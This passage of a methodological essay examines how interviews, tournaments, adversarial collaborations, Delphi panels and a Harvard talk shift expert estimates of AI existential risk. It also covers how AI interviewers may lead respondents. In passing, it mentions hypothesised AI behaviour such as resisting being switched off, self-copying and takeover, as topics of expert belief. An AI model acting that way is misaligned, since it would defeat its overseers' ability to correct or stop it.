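Gates's team disclosed nearly all of these problems, including the skipped questions, the unblinded tagging and the lack of thorough checking. It also published lessons for recruiting researchers to AI safety, advising recruiters to find out early whether someone expects advanced AI at all and to offer concrete problems close to the person's existing work. Gates planned to contact more people in reinforcement learning and statistical inference and fewer in computer vision, but warned that the data on fields were chaotic.

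The project had other links to recruitment. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), which announced the June talk, neutrally describes a study of how researchers see the benefits and risks of their work, then lists readings on AI risk and funders for people who want to work on safety. The team's website, *Interviews*, offers a walkthrough that sets common responses from researchers beside potential counterarguments. In *AI Risk Discussions website*, a post announcing a site with the same material, the team hoped that people could forward the site to technical AI researchers. The analysis had support from an organisation whose purpose, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, was outreach to such researchers. Gates later founded Arkose, which the profile page *Vael Gates* describes as a nonprofit that supports machine learning researchers interested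 in AI safety.

There is a good case for trying to persuade interviewees while measuring their views. Most of these researchers had never heard the arguments, and they work on the technology, so telling them about a possible danger seems like a service to them. A discussion also brings out objections that a questionnaire wouldn't list, such as that humans have alignment problems too. The interviewees don't seem to have resented this approach, since 82 of the 86 answered the follow-up and 72 of those let Gates publish their transcripts. Anyone who thinks the danger is as great as Gates does could reasonably value 12 researchers taking new action above cleaner data.

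The main objection to trying to persuade interviewees is about informed consent. The email asked people to describe their views, and someone may agree to that without agreeing to spend an hour with an interviewer who hopes to change them. Gates conducted 86 of the interviews as an academic study under an ethics board. The other 11 were not a university project, according to Gates's post about them, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Even if a board approves, people who feel misled may refuse the next study, and most of those who refuse will be sceptics. People who were persuaded may answer other surveys, where their new opinions will look like independent evidence that the profession is worried.

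Arguing with interviewees does little harm to any one of them, since academics argue with each other constantly and an adult on a video call can always disagree or hang up. But it can change what they believe, which is a problem for a reader who wants to know what AI researchers think.

A full warning at the start would bias the answers, because telling people "we hope to persuade you" creates a very strong demand characteristic. Splitting the interview avoids most of the conflict between warning people and measuring their views. The interviewer can collect the person's views first, then say, "That's the end of the study. I have views of my own on this, and I'm happy to talk about them if you'd like." People who say yes have given real consent to hear the argument, and their recorded answers come from before it. However, the researchers learn less about how people who say no would react to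 the arguments.

### Interviews that left the arguments out

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer worked from a standard list of questions about what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how probable that was, what would reduce the risk, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The interviewer avoided the details of technical concepts and philosophical arguments, and asked the experts to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others.

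The answers were more divided than the interviewer had expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four thought it would be quite different. Takeover by an AI with the wrong goals was the most common story of catastrophe, but only seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. An interviewer who had opened with a vivid account of an AI takeover would probably have heard more about takeovers and less about other risks, such as the collapse of institutions.

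The write-up also counts views more carefully than the "ever said valid" rule does. In it, "N respondents held view X" means that at least N people held the view and thought it important enough to raise, and that the rest may not have discussed it. However, the interviewer asked only some people how many big breakthroughs human-level AI would need, and guessed the others' answers "from the vibe of the conversation". The write-up acknowledges this with a joke, but a chart still shows the guesses beside the real answers.

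Leaving out the arguments didn't make the sample neutral. Everyone the interviewer approached already accepted to some extent that AI was an existential risk. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many interviewees criticised it. The questions also changed over time, and according to the write-up, there were probably uncontrolled framing effects. In one question, the interviewer asked people to imagine a world in which the safety community's work had prevented a catastrophe, which is reasonable to ask its members but would be a leading question for Ruth.

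This style is much easier with experts who have known the arguments for years. With people like most of Gates's interviewees, the interviewer has to introduce unfamiliar ideas without arguing for them.

### Keeping the interviewer's opinion out

The interviewer should collect the expert's first answers before describing any argument. The expert can type a probability and a sentence of reasons into a form, so that the interviewer's reaction doesn't affect the number. This also gives the researchers a written record that is harder to reinterpret later.

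Neutral questions let experts say what they think without giving them a claim to agree with. "Have you considered that an AI would try to avoid being switched off?" suggests the answer, whereas an expert asked "What do you think an AI would do if people tried to switch it off?" may or may not come up with that answer herself. Questions that contain two claims need to be split so that the expert can say how likely a behaviour is and, separately, how much harm it would do.

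The interviewer also needs a fixed set of follow-up questions to ask whether or not they like the answer. "Can you say more about that?" and "What would change your mind?" work equally well for a sceptic and for someone who expects doom by 2035. An interviewer who does challenge people should at least challenge everyone. Gates's replies to objections were often sensible, but nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the reasoning of researchers who agreed with the arguments.

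If the study needs reactions to arguments, the experts should get the case for each side. A supporter of each side should write its text, the two texts should be about the same length, and a computer should randomize their order, because the order may affect which one people find convincing. It helps if the interviewer reads the texts aloud word for word or the expert reads them on screen, because interviewers using their own words give a better explanation of the argument they believe.

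A study with only one interviewer can't measure how much the interviewer affects the results. Gates, who conducted all 97 interviews, thought the interviewer's attitude mattered a lot and compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are to change, whatever the arguments. Gates also thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, know AI well and have a Stanford position. A study could estimate the interviewer's effect by randomly assigning experts to two or more interviewers, ideally one worried about AI and one not, and comparing their results.

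After the interviews, people who don't know what the researchers hope to find should code the transcripts, with at least two of them coding each passage independently. Removing the interviewer's words helps where the answers still make sense without them. The coders should write their rule for contradictory answers before they see any, and the report should show how the totals change under a different rule.

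Percentages of agreement between coders can mislead. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with chat interviews in which two coders scored answers from 1 to 5, without labels showing who had conducted the interview. For relevance, the coders gave identical scores 93% of the time, but almost every answer got a 5, so they would have agreed nearly as often by giving 5s out of habit. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was only 0.37. For how specific the answers were, the scores matched exactly only 53% of the time, yet alpha was 0.65, just short of the 0.667 researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions.

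### Interviews run by AI systems

An AI interviewer doesn't get bored, can follow a fixed list of neutral questions, and won't go easier on a frustrated sceptic unless someone has told it to. On highly structured surveys, AI systems seem to keep to the script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found that none of three studies reported an interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI system gave 104 members of a US opinion panel a 30-minute survey of 123 questions, with the questions and answer options in random order. Researchers could randomise the order of opposing arguments in the same way.

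Open conversation is harder. Guven and colleagues interviewed 41 university students by text about times when they had needed help with their studies. They randomly assigned each student either a trained human interviewer who was not an expert or a small AI model, and the students knew which they had. Both interviewers had the same guide and instructions, which included avoiding leading questions.

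| | Human interviewers | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Average length of an answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Average total text from the student | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

The AI interviewer collected far more text overall because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while human interviewers took about 39. Students gave it shorter and slightly less specific answers, though those differences could be due to chance. They may have skipped questions because refusing a machine feels less rude. That could be an advantage, since an expert who would politely make up a probability for a human interviewer might skip the question when a machine asks it.

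The experiment measured how long, specific and relevant the answers were, but not whether the questions were leading. Instructing an interviewer to avoid leading questions doesn't guarantee that it will. In a sample conversation included to show the paper's chat window, someone says they first thought about the green transition at about 20. The interviewer then asks what "specific event or experience" at that age prompted this. There may not have been one, but a cooperative person will probably think of something.

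The best evidence that AI interviewers can lead people comes from *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025). Barari, Angbazo and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,800 Americans to different versions of a web survey on subjects such as the economy, news and jobs. In one version, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. When it categorised people's reasons for their view of the economy, 96% confirmed its choice, but independent human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot only 67% of the time.

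The respondents' choices were not necessarily more accurate than the coders', even though the respondents knew what they had meant. They chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it was the right category for between 10% and 40% of the answers, depending on the question. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. The damage was limited, because the categories people confirmed were about as common overall as in the other versions of the survey, and people who rejected the chatbot's choice often picked a similar one.

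Good interviewers, human or not, often restate an answer and ask the respondent to confirm it, which is risky in interviews about AI risk. If an expert gives a rambling answer and the interviewer says, "So you're mainly worried about losing control of these systems?", the expert will probably say yes. It is safer to ask experts to sum up their own answers. Follow-ups that only asked for more detail worked well in the NORC experiment, where they drew more specific answers and more reasons, though a few more people dropped out.

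Acquiescence may also affect the Gates follow-up, in which the original interviewer asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the interview had had a lasting effect. An open question, such as "What do you now think about the arguments we discussed, if anything?", would have been harder to analyse but also much harder to answer just to be polite.

AI interviewers may ask shallow follow-up questions, misunderstand answers or leave relevant details out of their summaries, so *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that researchers code the full transcripts, not the summaries. On the first day of the Danish experiment, the model repeated questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages, and the team had to discard four interviews. Guven and colleagues also point out that companies can update commercial models without notice, so the interviewer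 could change partway through a study. A bias in one model affects every interview in the same direction, while the biases of several human interviewers may partly cancel out.

When an AI interviews experts about AI risk, its performance is itself evidence about AI. An expert may raise their estimate of what AI will soon do after a fluent, perceptive interview, or lower it after half an hour with a chatbot that keeps repeating itself. The company behind the model may matter too. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes Anthropic Interviewer as a demonstration that AI can conduct interviews at scale and in many languages. If an AI company's own model asked Ruth how dangerous AI is, she would have reason to wonder which answer the company wanted. No participants in the experiments described here were asked about AI risk, so the size of these effects is unknown.

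Researchers who want to use an AI interviewer could at least check how often it leads people, by having blind raters mark each question that suggests an answer. They should compare both the rate and the total number of leading questions with those of human interviewers, because an AI that asks more questions can have a lower rate but a higher total. For example, suppose one in ten of a person's questions is leading and one in fifteen of an AI's. If each asked questions as fast as in the Danish experiment, an expert would hear about 1.4 leading questions from the person and about two from the AI.

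## Letting experts hear arguments and each other

Careful interviewers try not to influence experts, but some researchers deliberately expose people to arguments, or to one another, and record any change in their estimates. Their aim may be to get forecasts that have survived criticism, or to find out whether argument can settle disagreements about AI.

### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The organisers of the XPT wanted participants to change one another's minds. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they told applicants that teams would write explanations meant to persuade others. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, joined teams that mixed the two groups, and then read another team's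 arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until then, so Karger and colleagues had proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute in such tournaments. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other team's median answer. If the teams can't collude, their best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude, which means thinking hard about the question itself. The XPT paid bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

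Four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either superforecasters or AI experts, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The superforecasters' final medians were 0.38% for AI-caused extinction and 2.13% for the broader category of AI catastrophe, while the AI experts' were 3% and 12%. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants did not materially change their views, so a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

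Participants who joined the forum discussion of the announcement mostly blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads with about a dozen people, most of whom they knew only by username. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the forecast by then. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The experts also may not have been much better informed than the people they were trying to persuade. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts in his part of the tournament.

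Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, confirmation bias. Two people who started from the same assumptions and weighed evidence perfectly would move closer together as they shared it, but people who look for evidence that confirms their opinion may not, especially when the event is so distant that they will never be proven wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this explanation. They gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

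Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Their skill at prediction is not in itself a good reason to trust their estimates more. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is close to the typical one will predict the typical one well without any special insight.

Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. A commenter on the announcement gave dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Perhaps a more typical group of experts would have started closer to the superforecasters.

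Later events haven't shown which group should have moved toward the other's view. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and that both underestimated progress in AI. The experts had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

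### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two sides had simply not spent enough time on each other's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually under a neutral moderator, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the design and results.

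The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the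 median concerned participant spent 31.

Part of that difference came from assigned reading. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable readings or sessions making the case for doubt, so if reading and expert testimony were enough to persuade people, the sceptics should have changed their views most.

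The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely changed, rising from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean estimate, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

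How much the two sides converged depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between their medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. On a logarithmic scale it shrank by only about 7%, because the concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times.

Little of this movement seems to have come from the debate. The language model GPT-4 had just appeared, and politicians and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they now expected better policy. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. One had shifted some probability to futures in which AI takes over without causing what the project defined as a catastrophe, either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sixth gave no reason.

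The organisers also surveyed both groups at the end to check whether they had understood each other. Each could list the other side's main arguments, mostly in terms the other side would have accepted. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the case for concern left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The omitted point may be one of the most important, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a small number whichever outcome is at the end. The same person could therefore find both extinction and safety unlikely, depending on which steps she lists.

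Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone. Compared with the concerned group, they expected AI systems to develop goals that lead to extinction less often and society to respond better to the danger. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of a list of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread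 misery.

The two groups also had deeper differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. Groups with such different starting points could both reason well for 80 hours and still disagree, so their failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone was looking only for confirming evidence.

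The search for cruxes produced about 250 ideas, of which 33 became quick forecasts and four became detailed ones. One of the best was whether evaluators would find self-copying AI models by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5. This is partly because people who are nearly certain can expect only small changes of mind on average, even if one rare discovery would alarm them. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later giving it 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

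Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether the result showed that the arguments were weak. One thought that a long, complicated argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is not good enough. Another replied that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, because the sceptic can always point out that it has never happened before. Both points are reasonable, but the sceptics' records were for events within about two years. Those records show that the sceptics use evidence well when there is plenty of it, but are weaker evidence that they judge theoretical arguments well.

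Little change in belief is also normal for this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

### Showing a panel its own answers

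Experts can also influence one another without talking. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show them the group's ratings and reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague or clinging to a position they have defended in public.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. The panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to dangerous capabilities, by dividing probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for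 AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These numbers are much higher than the XPT's, but "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to society.

That definition also shows why feedback can be useful. Suppose Ruth thinks only of deaths and gives false information a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a colleague counts financial losses and gives it 25%. After reading the colleague's reasons, Ruth raises her answer to 20%. Her opinion about AI hasn't changed, but she now understands what the question meant, and the two of them never disagreed as much as their first answers suggested. Saeri and colleagues wanted feedback to remove this sort of artificial disagreement. Sometimes a question is too unclear for that to work. When the panel rated the risk of harm to AI systems themselves, the scale had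 no category for such harm, and several experts explained that their ratings mainly reflected confusion about the question.

But the same feedback can act as an anchor. An expert with no firm view who sees that the panel's average is 20% may adopt it as a respectable answer, even if the panel is anonymous. If the ratings are closer together in the final round, the experts may have learned from each other's reasons, corrected misreadings or drifted towards the middle. Showing some of the panel the reasons without the numbers would help to distinguish these explanations.

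Dropouts can also make experts appear to change their minds. Suppose the 272 experts gave a risk an average of 20% in the first round, and the 58 who later left had averaged 10%. The remaining 214 would then average 22.7% without anyone changing an answer. To avoid this error, a study has to compare the first and last answers of the people who gave both. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, which should help anyone who wants to check for it.

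Many of the panellists also co-authored the paper, though their individual answers stayed anonymous. Knowing they would sign the results probably encouraged them to take the task seriously, but it may also have made them keener for the panel to agree on something worth publishing.

### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper on the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped study his own persuasiveness.

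About 180 people attended the event. They could fill in the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after it, and the analysis uses the 89 whose two responses could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same range both times. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

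The change was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The averages are less precise than they look. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares gave each range its middle value, so one step in the centre of the scale counts as 20 points. Nine of the 15 newcomers went up. If each of them moved one such step, the group's average would rise by exactly 12 points. Two experts moving down one such step would produce the experts' whole 4-point fall. With only ten experts, that fall could easily be chance.

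The pattern in the table may be partly an illusion, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who have just found an hour of argument convincing may conclude that they knew little beforehand, while people who heard nothing to change their minds may feel that they knew it all already. Either reaction would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were, even if actual familiarity made no difference. Asking before the event would have avoided this.

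The talk may also have changed answers without changing beliefs. Everyone knew that the speaker thought the danger was extreme, and, as Orne remarked, people who take the same test twice know that a change is expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and say that anonymity reduces it somewhat. They argue that beliefs did change, since people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But someone responding to social pressure might well report more confidence too.

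The paper's likelihood ratios don't settle the matter either. For the newcomers, the ratio is 512 to 1 in favour of a real upward trend over random movement. That is 2 to the ninth power, because all nine newcomers moved the same way. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but politeness would also have moved all nine in the same direction.

The extra confidence is itself a reason for caution. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 among people with little familiarity, compared with 0.3 overall. They had listened for an hour to one of the field's most committed advocates and had not had time to find out how his critics would reply.

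### Do people worry because they have read more?

If arguments persuade newcomers, the people who know the arguments best should be the most worried. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students, found something like this. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with statements about AI. Despite the title, his main results measure agreement with these statements, so they can't be compared directly with estimates of the probability of extinction.

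Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the idea behind Gates's argument about AI systems avoiding being switched off, or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was bigger for "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

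Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the fellowship programme where he did the project, and they made up about 9% of respondents. They knew the vocabulary and were worried. A group this small can create a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else. Repeating the calculation with only the academics would show whether this happened.

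The vocabulary is also a poor test of knowledge, because knowing the terms partly reflects whom someone reads. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", one of the four terms, for a proposal about what an advanced AI should aim at. A critic who had thought hard about whether machines would resist being switched off, but had never read work from Yudkowsky's circle, would count as unfamiliar.

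In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four texts: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. People rated the same statements before and after reading. There was a slight trend towards concern, too small to distinguish from chance.

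That is only weak evidence against learning as the explanation. The reading took less than five minutes, and 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing just the answers given after the reading would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's change is more sensitive, but it would still have missed the effect of a text that moved its readers by a tenth of a point.

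The other studies suggest that learning alone can't explain who worries. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments after 80 hours and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with their estimates before the talk. But the collaboration's organisers picked the sceptics for their scepticism, and the Harvard audience chose to come, so neither group shows what would happen if ordinary AI researchers spent a month on the subject. Selection probably explains more of Field's pattern than he allows, though I would not rule out a modest effect of learning.

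### Comparing an evening with eight weeks

An evening at Harvard seems to have raised people's estimates more than eight weeks of debate raised the sceptics'. One possible reason is that newcomers have few existing thoughts on the subject to weigh against a new argument. In Zaller and Feldman's model, people average the considerations that come to mind, so someone with two reasons to worry and two reasons not to is evenly balanced. If a speaker adds five worrying reasons and one reassuring one, seven of that person's ten reasons are now worrying. For someone who begins with fifty on each side, the same talk raises the worrying share to only 52%. This would also fit the many changes of mind reported by Gates's interviewees, most of whom had been new to the arguments.

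Opponents in a long debate also have time to reply. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one in front of an audience that had come to hear him. In the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic troubled by an argument could ask ten other sceptics about it the next day. People who have explained their estimates in writing may also be reluctant to abandon them. And a survey taken in the lecture hall measures opinions while the argument is fresh, whereas the collaboration's final estimates came after weeks in which the impression could fade.

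All of this assumes that the talk had a larger effect, but the difference nearly disappears on the log-odds scale, which doesn't exaggerate changes in the middle of the range as much as percentage points do.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience (89) | 50.5% | 56.9% | rose by a factor of 1.29 |
| Concerned participants (11) | 28.4% | 23.8% | fell by a factor of 1.27 |
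| Sceptics (11) | 0.54% | 0.46% | fell by a factor of 1.17 |

By this measure, the concerned participants moved about as far as the Harvard audience, but in the opposite direction. The Harvard survey would not have registered the sceptics' changes, because its lowest range was "under 5%" and every sceptic began and ended below that. All of these changes are much smaller than the effect of asking the public for "1 in X" odds with examples.

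The difference between the questions affects the comparison even more. Respondents to the Harvard survey had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Three of the concerned participants in the collaboration lowered their estimates because they expected more intervention. That expectation would have given them no reason to change their answer to the Harvard question.

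The participants also differed. The Harvard audience had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title. The sceptics in the collaboration came from the XPT, where they had heard the case for concern and kept their estimates below 1%. Choosing people who have already resisted an argument is useful for studying disagreement, but it is a poor test of how persuasive the argument is. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign AI researchers from one group to either a talk or a long exchange, then ask them all the same question several weeks later.

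### Recording the view before or after the argument

If hearing arguments can change people's estimates, a researcher has to decide which estimates to report. The political scientist James Fishkin has long argued for recording opinions after people have deliberated. In his method, deliberative polling, researchers survey a random sample of the public and then invite its members to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance, discuss the issues in small groups with neutral moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree. They then take the same survey again. Fishkin wants to know what people would think under good conditions, whereas an ordinary poll shows what they think when they have paid little attention to a subject.

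There is a strong case for letting AI researchers hear arguments and talk to each other before they give a final estimate. Many of them have no settled estimate, so their first answer is largely a reaction to the wording. A doctor's diagnosis is not an expert opinion if she hasn't examined the patient. A view that has survived criticism is also better evidence of what someone believes. The sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% is almost the same as their first, but it deserves more weight because people who disagreed had spent eight weeks trying to change it.

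However, opinions formed after hearing arguments represent only the people who heard them. If a minister wants to know whether AI researchers will support a new safety rule, the researchers' current opinions are a better guide than the ones they would form after a weekend of discussion they will never attend. Even if the discussion was good, it would be misleading to report the figure from after it as what "AI researchers think".

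Whoever prepares the materials also gains a lot of influence. Fishkin's method depends on balance, and the AI studies fall well short of it. The collaboration gave its sceptics a reading list from the other side. Three of Field's four texts were warnings and none made the case against worrying. The Harvard event had a speaker on one side and a moderator who raised objections on behalf of the other. Even a fair-minded organiser would struggle to define balance here, because an AI safety researcher and someone who thinks extinction is a distraction from present harms would disagree about how much of the weekend should be about extinction.

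Fishkin's argument also fits politics better than forecasting. When voters have thought carefully about prisons or taxes, their considered preference matters because both the preference and the decision are theirs. An estimate of extinction risk has to be accurate to be useful, so thinking harder helps only if it improves accuracy. There is little evidence that it does. Most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions about the next year or two, and the XPT's short-run results gave no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

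A survey that claims to describe a profession should lead with the answers experts gave before hearing the arguments. For planning, I would give more weight to answers from people who have heard the best case on both sides, provided that the organisers publish the materials and explain how they chose the participants. Researchers can collect both kinds of answer from the same people if they first ask before the discussion. They should also ask everyone who changes their estimate why they did so. Without those explanations, a reader of the adversarial collaboration would see the concerned group's median fall from 25% to 20% and conclude that the sceptics had won some of the argument, when half of the people who lowered their estimates were reacting to the news.

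## Testing whether the asking changed anything

Experts who change their estimates can usually give a reason, but they may be wrong about the cause. Ruth might attribute her increase from 5% to 8% to a news story that she read only because a survey had made her curious. Gates's interviewees had the same difficulty when they reported lasting effects. To learn the effect of asking, researchers have to compare people they have questioned with similar people they haven't.

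### Comparison groups

The simplest comparison uses an unasked control group. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 AI authors in half, send the extinction question to one half in January, and send it to everyone in July. Any news in between reaches both halves, so apart from chance, a difference between them in July must come from the January survey. This comparison measures the whole effect of asking, called reactivity, but doesn't show which part of the survey caused it.

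The researchers have to compare everyone they wrote to in January with everyone they didn't. If they compared only the people who replied in January with the control group, they couldn't separate the effect of answering from differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. But including the people who didn't reply dilutes the effect. If 15% reply, as in the 2023 ESPAI, and answering raises a person's estimate by 5 points, the average for the whole January group rises by only 0.75 points. The researchers would do better to recruit people first, by asking them to take part in "one or two short surveys this year", and then choose at random who gets the January one.

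Organisers who don't want to leave anyone out of a panel can ask everyone eventually and choose at random when each person starts. In a panel of 300, for example, 100 people could start in January, 100 in May and 100 in September. In May, the January starters answer for the second time and the May starters for the first, so the difference between their answers is the panel conditioning caused by one earlier round. By September the panel contains people with two earlier rounds, one and none, which shows whether the effect grows. If a startling new AI model comes out in April, it affects all three groups and cancels out of the comparison.

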